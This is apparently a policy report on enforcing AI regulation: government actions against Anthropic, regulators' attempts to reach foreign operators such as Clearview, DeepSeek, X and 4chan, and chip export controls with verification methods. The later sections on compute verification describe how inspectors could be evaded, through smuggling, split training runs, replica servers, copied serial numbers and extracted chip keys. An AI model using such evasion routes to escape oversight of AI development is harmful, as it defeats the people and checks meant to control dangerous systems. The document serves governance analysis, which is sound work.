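There is little sign that Lutnick was punishing a critic. The tip came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and he lifted the controls in under three weeks. But the president had recently called Anthropic "out-of-control", and the letter gave no reasons, so the company could reasonably wonder whether it was being punished. Published criteria would have protected Lutnick too, by letting him show that he would treat a friendlier company the same way.

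Without criteria, the threat of a shutdown also gives companies less reason to be careful. In the inspection model, punishment stops deterring when it hits compliant companies as often as offenders. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. If that work doesn't make a sudden shutdown less likely, the next company has less reason to do it.

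In the Pentagon dispute, the government demanded fewer restrictions on AI. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that companies can't keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon can label them a supply chain risk over any safeguard it dislikes, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. A stronger enforcer would therefore make AI safer only if the law also limited what the enforcer could demand.

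### What could courts and Congress check?

Courts are best at checking whether officials had the authority to act, followed the required steps and gave their real reasons. Before using the statute at issue in the San Francisco case, for example, the secretary has to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing showing which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. Judges are much less willing to second-guess officials' assessment of the risk. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a wartime supply of AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

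Export-control orders are harder to challenge than the Pentagon's label. Lin called the label arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law. A company could still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the department exceeded its authority under the statute because access to a hosted model isn't an export.

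Even a strong legal case might come too late. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and her final ruling took more than five months. The export order lasted only 18 days.

Congress could write better rules for emergencies. It could let the Commerce Department stop a deployment first but require the department to give the company its reasons and evidence within a few days. The order could expire after a month unless independent testers confirmed the danger, and the company could have a fast appeal in the meantime. A hearing before the order would be a mistake, because the company could use the time to publish the weights. Congress could also decide whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model counts as an export, which would settle the main legal doubt about the June order.

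Merely informing Congress is a weak check. Hegseth wrote to several committees about the supply chain label in March, as the law requires. But he sent the letters after the label had taken effect, and they did not describe any less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

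## What can a regulator do when a foreign operator rejects its authority?

Lutnick could stop two AI models within a day because Anthropic's managers and money were in the United States. A regulator in Rome or London often can't reach the managers or money of an American or Chinese operator. Several regulators have still tried to enforce their rules, and the companies' responses have ranged from full compliance to ignoring the regulator.

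### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

International lawyers distinguish *jurisdiction to prescribe*, a state's authority to make rules for someone, from *jurisdiction to enforce*, its authority to compel them to obey. Jurisdiction to prescribe can extend far beyond a state's borders. For example, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers a company anywhere in the world if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

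A regulator's power to enforce its rules normally ends at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. A Dutch regulator in The Hague can therefore fine a New York company, but it can't send anyone to New York to take the money.

The regulator could ask an American court to collect its fine. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as those over unpaid bills, but they have long refused to enforce foreign taxes and penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A regulator's fine looks very much like a penalty, so if the company has no property in the regulator's own country, the fine may be worth almost nothing. A €30m fine that a company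 has a 2 percent chance of paying deters about as well as a €600,000 fine it is sure to pay.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and charges police forces and security agencies to search them. A client uploads a picture and gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared. The company says it has more than 60 billion images.

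Four EU regulators fined Clearview for collecting Europeans' faces without a legal basis. Italy and Greece each fined it €20m in 2022. The Greek fine was more than twice that regulator's previous record, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. France also fined it €20m that October and gave it two months to stop collecting faces and delete those it had. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* reports that France imposed a further €5.2m in April 2023 because Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. In May 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5m and issued four orders that effectively required it to end its operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). The fines total €95.7m, excluding up to €5.1m that the Dutch regulator threatened for continued violations.

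Clearview denied that the regulators had any authority over it. After the first French fine, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it had no clients or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law, as Fortune (2024) reported. This argument is legally weak, because the GDPR covers companies that monitor people in the EU, even those with no office or customers there. But Clearview's absence did create a practical problem for the regulators, who had no office to search and no local account to freeze.

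Clearview AI did not appeal against the EU fines, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. An appeal would have cost money and gained the company very little as long as nobody could collect the fines. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* says Clearview has not paid. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* says the company refused to comply or pay "except in limited cases" but does not name any, so Clearview may have paid a small amount.

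Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers, because they could enforce fines against police forces in their own countries. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service. By 2024, Clearview was telling the Dutch regulator that it served only agencies outside the EU. Pressure on customers kept European police from using the database, but European faces remained in it.

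The Dutch regulator has said it also wants to hold the company's managers personally liable if they knew of the violations and could have stopped them, according to Biometric Update. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. Executives who are convicted could face prison if they travel to Europe. The threat of prison might work better than another fine, because it falls on the people who decide whether to comply. But a prosecutor must first agree to bring the case, and the United States is unlikely to extradite anyone for conduct that isn't a crime there.

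### The British case

The UK is the only European country where Clearview fought in court. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, fined it £7.5m and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025.

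In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal rejected the argument that Clearview falls outside the law because its clients are foreign police and security agencies, according to the official summary. The tribunal also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, so that it can include automated collection and sorting of data for later profiling, even if no human is watching. A company can also fall under the law because its work relates to a client's monitoring. On that reading, British law could reach many foreign AI companies that scrape the web to build systems for profiling people.

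Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argues that the law covers only those who do the monitoring themselves. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO, replies that only governments can claim government immunity (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also says that the deletion order would put it out of business (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is presumably because it can't tell which of its billions of faces belong to UK residents. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners.

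The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which must decide whether the fine and the order were justified. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has no presence in the UK. The ICO might therefore have the fine upheld after more than four years of litigation and still have to collect it in America.

A Canadian court reached a similar result in February 2026. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) reports that the court upheld British Columbia's finding against Clearview even though the company had stopped doing business in the province. Courts in several countries now agree that their privacy laws cover Clearview, but this hasn't made it easier to collect money from the company.

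American courts have had much more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a Chicago judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23 percent of the company's value.

### How far did Italy's block of DeepSeek hold?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its phone app worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

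On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante, 2025), records that the app was no longer in the stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. The Garante found that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service in Italy and had failed to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR requires many foreign companies to do. A representative would have given the Garante someone to write to, but a company that thinks the law doesn't apply to it has no reason to appoint one.

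Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, addressed its DeepSeek order to the company. Newspapers reported that Italy had blocked DeepSeek, but the Garante had no power to make internet providers cut off the website. It wrote to an association of smaller providers to point out the violation. The providers said they were open to dialogue but blocked nothing, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Italian law already requires providers to block pirated football and illegal betting, so they had the technology to block DeepSeek, but no statute let the Garante require it.

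Berlin's data protection regulator tried to get DeepSeek's app removed through the app stores. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from Germany or make its data transfers to China lawful. When the company did not comply, the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). Such a notice obliges a store to review the app but not to remove it. By August Google had refused and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises this method because it makes the stores decide complicated privacy disputes, and because an app could be illegal in one EU country and legal in another. A binding court order would address most of that criticism, but it would take longer.

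DeepSeek cooperated much more with Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also protects consumers. According to PPC Land, the AGCM opened a case on 2 April 2025 because DeepSeek didn't properly warn users that its chatbot can make things up. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January that DeepSeek had offered commitments and that the authority had made them binding and closed the case. The chat window now carries a permanent warning in Italian.

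The company still had no office outside China, so the AGCM had no more leverage over it than the Garante did. The most likely reason it complied only with the AGCM is that adding a line of text under a chat window took almost no effort, while obeying the Garante would have meant leaving the Italian market or rebuilding the way the service handles data. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the AGCM's demand was shallow and the Garante's was deep.

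### Five authorities and one chatbot

Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Many of the pictures showed women who had not consented, and some showed children. Authorities in five places acted within about a month, so the case is unusually good for comparing different methods against the same operator.

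Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and demanded an explanation from X. Malaysia blocked it a day later, after its regulator had sent two notices demanding effective safeguards and found that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Both blocks were easy to get around with a *VPN*, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February after X sent a letter listing its measures, but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

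Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken its duties to assess risks and remove illegal images. Ofcom could investigate X, where the pictures spread, but the way British law treats chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of images in the separate Grok app. In early February it was still gathering evidence and expected the work to take months.

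The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened a proceeding under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features. The Act sets no deadline for a decision. Prosecutors in Paris searched X's offices there on 3 February in a criminal investigation they had begun a year earlier and later extended to Grok. They also summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political. It is unclear whether any of the three European cases had ended in a final decision by December.

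X made its main changes early. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user on X, and that it would block the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Reporters who tested Grok in early February could still get sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it those people had not consented.

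The EU proceeding and the Paris search came after these changes, so they can't have caused them, though X may have expected something similar. The effect of the Asian blocks is harder to separate from that of Ofcom's investigation and the one California's attorney general announced on the 14th. One clear advantage of the blocks is that Malaysia and Indonesia could require specific safeguards before restoring access, which gave X a reason to comply quickly. Investigators in Europe had to build a case first.

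### How Brazil made X comply

X had faced a much larger block in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered it to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Musk called this censorship. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The closure also removed the staff the court could reach.

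Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it didn't, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the site nationwide, and he set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX, reasoning that the two companies belonged to the same group. Starlink, which needed a Brazilian licence to operate, at first refused to block X, then gave in.

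In mid-September the court took 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts to cover X's fines. X then rerouted its traffic and briefly became reachable again, and Moraes threatened a fine of 5 million reais a day. X later named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid what it still owed. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

This worked because Brazil had three things that the Garante lacked in its dispute with DeepSeek: more than 20 million users whom X wanted back, money within the court's reach, and internet providers that had to obey. But it had serious drawbacks. Those users lost a service that most used lawfully, and Starlink's owners, including investors with no stake in X, paid part of X's debts. A panel of the court upheld the block unanimously, but a single judge had issued the orders, imposed the fines and decided when X had complied.

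### 4chan and the power to cut off a service

4chan, an American message board, has no British office or staff. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for the assessment of illegal content that the Online Safety Act requires, and got no answer. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 that October, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added £520,000, mostly because the site had no age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refuses to pay. It and another forum sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that the demands violate Americans' right to free speech. Ofcom says it is immune from the suit because it is a public body of a foreign state. Even if the court agrees, its ruling won't make 4chan pay the fines.

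If an operator refuses to comply with the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for a *service restriction order*, which can require payment firms to stop processing the site's income, advertising networks to stop placing ads on it, and search engines to remove it from their results. If that isn't enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can ask for an *access restriction order*, which requires internet providers or app stores to block the site. The court must consider whether the order is proportionate and how it affects other people's rights. In urgent cases, it can make a temporary order before Ofcom has finished investigating.

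These orders apply to other firms, most of which will comply even when the operator ignores Ofcom. A British broadband company will obey a British court, but a foreign advertising network with no British business may be as hard to reach as 4chan itself. A site that takes cryptocurrency depends less on payment firms, and determined users can get past a block with a VPN.

Foreign operators often block users in the regulator's country. In November 2026, after Ofcom had contacted 25 services at high risk of spreading intimate images without consent, several blocked British users, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Others introduced a system for detecting such images. A site that earns little in Britain loses little money by leaving, and its departure gives Ofcom much of what it wants without a court case.

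### Market size, open weights and foreign pressure

A block can cost an operator no more than the market is worth to it. Suppose a country brings Tarnholm $50m a year and demands that the company withdraw Wren worldwide, at a cost of $1bn. Tarnholm will leave the country. If the country asks only for changes within its own borders, Tarnholm may well agree. Small states can therefore often get changes to the service their own residents use, but they will struggle to change the model itself. The EU or the United States has a better chance because its market is worth more to operators.

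Blocking a service also protects only the people who would use it. It did nothing for Europeans in Clearview's database, who had never visited its website. Similarly, blocking a developer's chatbot in Italy wouldn't stop that developer's AI agent from attacking an Italian hospital from a server abroad.

A regulator loses most of its remaining options when the operator publishes its model's weights. DeepSeek publishes its models, so an Italian can download one and run it at home, or use it through another company. This need not concern the Garante, which objected to Italians' conversations ending up in China, because a copy run in Milan can keep them in Milan. But if a regulator objected to what the model can do, such as hack into power stations, removing the app and the website would achieve very little. The regulator could still act against large hosting companies and download sites, but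 not against everyone who already had a copy.

The operator's home government can also resist on its behalf. After the Commission fined X €120m in December 2025 in an older case, the US State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. In January a US official would not rule out any response if Britain banned X. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation. The US also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes from July to December 2025, mainly over his prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro but also over his orders to American platforms.

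None of this pressure clearly stopped a case. The Commission opened its Grok proceeding a month after the visa ban, and X had obeyed Moraes long before the sanctions. The pressure probably matters most when a regulator needs something from the other government, such as the evidence the French wanted. It may also deter regulators from opening some cases, but those are very hard to count.

The table measures each time from the formal step against the operator.

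| Lever | Case | Time to compliance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines without local assets | Clearview in the EU | No general compliance after more than four years | Other companies learn that refusal is cheap |
| Fines without local assets | 4chan in the UK | None; it refuses to pay | A lawsuit against the regulator in America |
| Order to the company alone | DeepSeek and the Garante | Website still open more than a month later | New users lost the app, existing users kept it |
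| Notice to app stores | DeepSeek in Berlin | None by August 2025, about two months | Apple and Google decide what is legal |
| Negotiated commitments | DeepSeek and the AGCM | About nine months | Few, but the demand was small |
| Formal investigation | Ofcom and X over Grok | Partial changes in two days, under pressure from several countries | Long uncertainty about the final decision |
| Search of offices | Paris and X | No change clearly due to the search | A dispute with the US government |
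| Block of one chatbot | Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia | 12 and 22 days | Lawful uses stop too |
| National block and seizure of money | X in Brazil | 39 days | Over 20 million users cut off, and an affiliate pays |

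## Can control of chips expose a violator and cut it off?

Cutting off a foreign AI company's chips, unlike blocking its chatbot, might stop it from training a more dangerous model at home, because frontier training needs thousands of chips and very few firms can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips most developers want, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those in Taiwan.

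In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the supply chain for AI chips with the one for nuclear material. Each sensitive product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes that governments let only companies that accept oversight of their training runs accumulate large numbers of the best chips. States could get chips on similar terms.

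Current American controls deny the best American chips to companies based in China whatever those companies do, so a Chinese developer can't regain access by behaving more safely. The controls may slow such a developer down, but they give it no reason to follow a safety rule. They are still the best available test of whether anyone can keep chips away from a determined buyer.

### How long would a hidden training run take?

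Suppose Tarnholm's country forbids it to train a successor to Wren, and the training would take 90 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 9 million chip-days. Tarnholm can't buy that many chips openly, but smugglers get it 10,000. With those, the run would take 900 days. If the company spreads the chips over ten rented buildings to avoid attention, and loses a quarter of their efficiency by sending data between sites, the run would take 1,200 days.

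The delay also gives inspectors more time. If they have a 3 percent chance of discovering the project each month, their total chance is about 9 percent for the 90-day run and about 70 percent for the 1,200-day run. The real difference is probably smaller, since a site with 100,000 chips is easier to notice. The delay also shrinks quickly as smugglers get more chips to one place. With 50,000 there, Tarnholm would finish in six months.

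### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors have to find out whether anyone has undeclared chips, and whether owners are using their declared chips as they claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends finding undeclared chips by tracking chips from the factory onward, rather than by searching for secret data centres. A few factories make the chips, whereas a developer can split a training run among many ordinary-looking buildings. A registry would record each chip's serial number and every change of owner. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

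Satellite images can reveal a large data centre under construction, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats them only as a supplement. Power use measured from a distance is also weak evidence, because ten thousand H200 chips at up to 700 watts each draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling, and plenty of factories use as much.

Inspectors can use *compute accounting* to check what declared chips are doing. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 30,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If its owner's records account for 29,000 of them, at most 1,000 were available for hidden work. Inspectors can test the records by rerunning random parts of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. But 500 data centres, each with 1,000 unexplained chip-days a month, could together complete Tarnholm's run in 18 months. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small sites.

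Instruments can make the accounts harder to falsify. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips worked, and network taps copy the data passing between them. Security features inside the chips could log the code they run. These logs would give inspectors the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. A simpler idea is to limit the chips' outside connections. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside can still answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a training run across thousands of chips. Inspectors could enforce that limit without seeing any code.

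| Method | What it can detect | Cooperation it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and site inspections | Missing or undeclared chips | Sellers keep records and owners admit inspectors | Inspections could start now |
| Remote location checks | Chips in the wrong country | Owners connect their chips and run the software | Early versions exist, but need better protection from tampering |
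| Satellite images | Large data centres | None | Available, but only a supplement |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the records don't explain | Owners let inspectors install and seal devices | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Network taps | Training that the owner has declared as something else | Both sides approve the device and its installation | Needs research; under two years' work for one version |
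| Logs inside the chip | The code and models a chip has run | Manufacturers and owners | Basic features are common, but not secure against a state |
| Staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Access to staff | Could start soon |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | A safe way for staff to report | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | None | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

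The methods that need no new technology depend on people. Interviewers have to catch accomplices in a lie, and a whistleblower programme needs at least one employee willing to take the risk of reporting. These methods are more likely to expose a project that needs hundreds of engineers than one that needs only twenty loyal ones.

Combining methods makes a violation much more likely to be detected. If three independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of detecting it, together they have a 78 percent chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six verification layers, each of which could eventually be enough by itself. For now, a capable state could probably get around the layers that rely on chips and devices.

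### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted exports of all its advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best public estimate, from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, is that 660,000 *H100-equivalents* had reached China anyway by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts a faster chip as more than one H100.

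Epoch estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is reassuring, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For example, the adjustment for undetected cases assumes that outsiders learn of roughly a quarter of all diversion, a figure Epoch based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

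Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware using more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that to as many as 1.5 million chips. If those were all recent B200s, they would equal over 3 million H100s, about twice the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis hasn't published the mix of chips, so nobody can check this.

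A single operator with 660,000 H100s could finish Tarnholm's forbidden run in two weeks. No company in China can do this because the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, though a government could perhaps requisition enough of them. The controls have probably still had some effect. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is surprisingly little for a country with so many strong AI developers.

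Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, and they allege that the defendants showed inspectors replica servers. The defendants have not been convicted. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that an intermediary bought about $2.5bn of servers, and that prosecutors say at least $510m worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Allen, in written testimony to a House committee, cites an earlier investigation in which smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

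An inspector who gives notice and then reads labels will therefore have a low β in the earlier deterrence condition. Surprise visits and a coded challenge that only the genuine chip can answer would help. But the buyers are mostly beyond American reach, and selling smuggled chips isn't a crime in China.

### Megaspeed and the halted inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch cites. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of around 111,000 H100s, enough to complete Tarnholm's run in 81 days. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows that none of the uncatalogued chips reached China. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities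 and by Nvidia found no violations.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia argues that Commerce had permitted the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

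In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting about the case. He said Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had allowed him to contact them. They refused, and Kessler told them to follow the regulations. Some investigators feared the contact could compromise the inquiry, because they hadn't ruled out Nvidia as a subject. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, notes that nobody has established that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision.

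A criminal case can justify pausing a parallel inquiry, but it doesn't fully explain why Commerce waited so long to restrict Megaspeed's purchases. Prosecutors need proof of a crime, but Commerce can put a company on its *Entity List*, a trade blacklist, because of a significant risk of diversion. Other agencies had proposed listing Megaspeed. Listing a suspect can alert it to an investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since at least the June visit.

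Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, 17 months after that visit. The same department had stopped Anthropic's models within a day. By the time Megaspeed was listed, the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China had become a public scandal. Beijing denies the accusation, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that the listing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned, and that it also covered a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba denies having diverted chips.

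Megaspeed now needs a licence to receive American exports, and Commerce will presumably refuse it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that the listing omits a footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods. The omission could matter because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Commerce rejects his reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so Commerce probably has the better argument about those chips.

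### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company could use chips without smuggling them. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," an investor told AFP in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A customer in Shenzhen could log in to chips that stayed in Malaysia, in full compliance with the controls.

On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule against this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. Tarnholm's run would take 33 years on 750 chips, so the limit is strict. It applies to the combined computing power of linked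 data centres, which makes it harder to split one large project into many small rentals.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also requires data centres to check whether a Chinese parent company owns a customer. If a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions, the supplier counts as knowing about a violation. A data centre that starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive needs a licence too. Those already serving one have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the sale.

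The duties could turn thousands of sellers and landlords into sources of information. But a landlord has to find out who really owns the customer, and may prefer not to look very hard. If a foreign data centre breaks the rule, Commerce can deny it further chips. That would hurt a centre that keeps expanding much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. It supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. Commerce now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these arrangements, though a court may disagree. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this position, with some sarcasm, as a surprise to the companies involved.

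### Location checks and chips that expire

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-American *neoclouds*, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these firms prove to the Commerce Department which chips they have and where they are, as Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports.

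Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel between the chip and its servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is around 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a server in Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. A faster reply shows that the chip is closer to Singapore than that. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

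The smuggler can cheat by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting the key in another machine in Singapore. The method also can't detect a customer who uses the chip remotely, because the chip is where it should be. Coverage is still small. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is probably about 1 percent or less of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia is separate from the neoclouds it monitors, but they are also its customers, so it has a commercial reason not to find too many violations.

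Location checks can expose diversion, but they can't stop a diverted chip from working. In Malay Mail's *Nvidia develops chip‑tracking tech to show where its AI processors really are* (2025), Nvidia said of its chips, "There is no kill switch." Some researchers have proposed chips whose licences must be renewed. Each chip would count its work and stop, or slow down, once it reached a limit. To continue, its owner would need a new code signed by the licensing body for that chip alone. If each licence lasted 30 days and wasn't renewed, Tarnholm's 10,000 smuggled chips would provide at most 300,000 chip-days, about 3 percent of what its run needs.

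This would be the most powerful form of chip control, because it would let an enforcer deny an operator the chips it already has. It would also be the most dangerous if misused. Whoever controlled the signing key could stop a hospital's computers as easily as a forbidden training run, and a thief with the key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such a mechanism. Even with that safeguard, foreign buyers may refuse the chips. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American politicians merely called for location checks.

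A state with good laboratories could also try to disable the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Developers could add one version to existing chips, but only if the owners handed over the chips.

### Old stocks, Chinese chips and smaller training runs

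Chips already in use are the most immediate gap in control. Those in China won't be returned, and a rule that applies only to new chips will take years to cover most of the world's supply. The gap narrows as old chips wear out and newer chips outperform them, provided that the newest ones don't also escape control.

China is also building its own AI chips. Huawei says its next one will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies export controls on chipmaking equipment and unreliable software for Chinese chips as obstacles. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, but will train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to. Refusing to sell Western chips to these developers therefore makes their training slower and more expensive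 but doesn't stop it.

Better training methods may weaken chip controls even if smuggling stops. If the computing needed for Tarnholm's run halved every year, 10,000 chips that need 900 days to finish it now would need only 225 days two years from now. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if such improvements, or better ways to train across distant sites, let developers manage without huge data centres.

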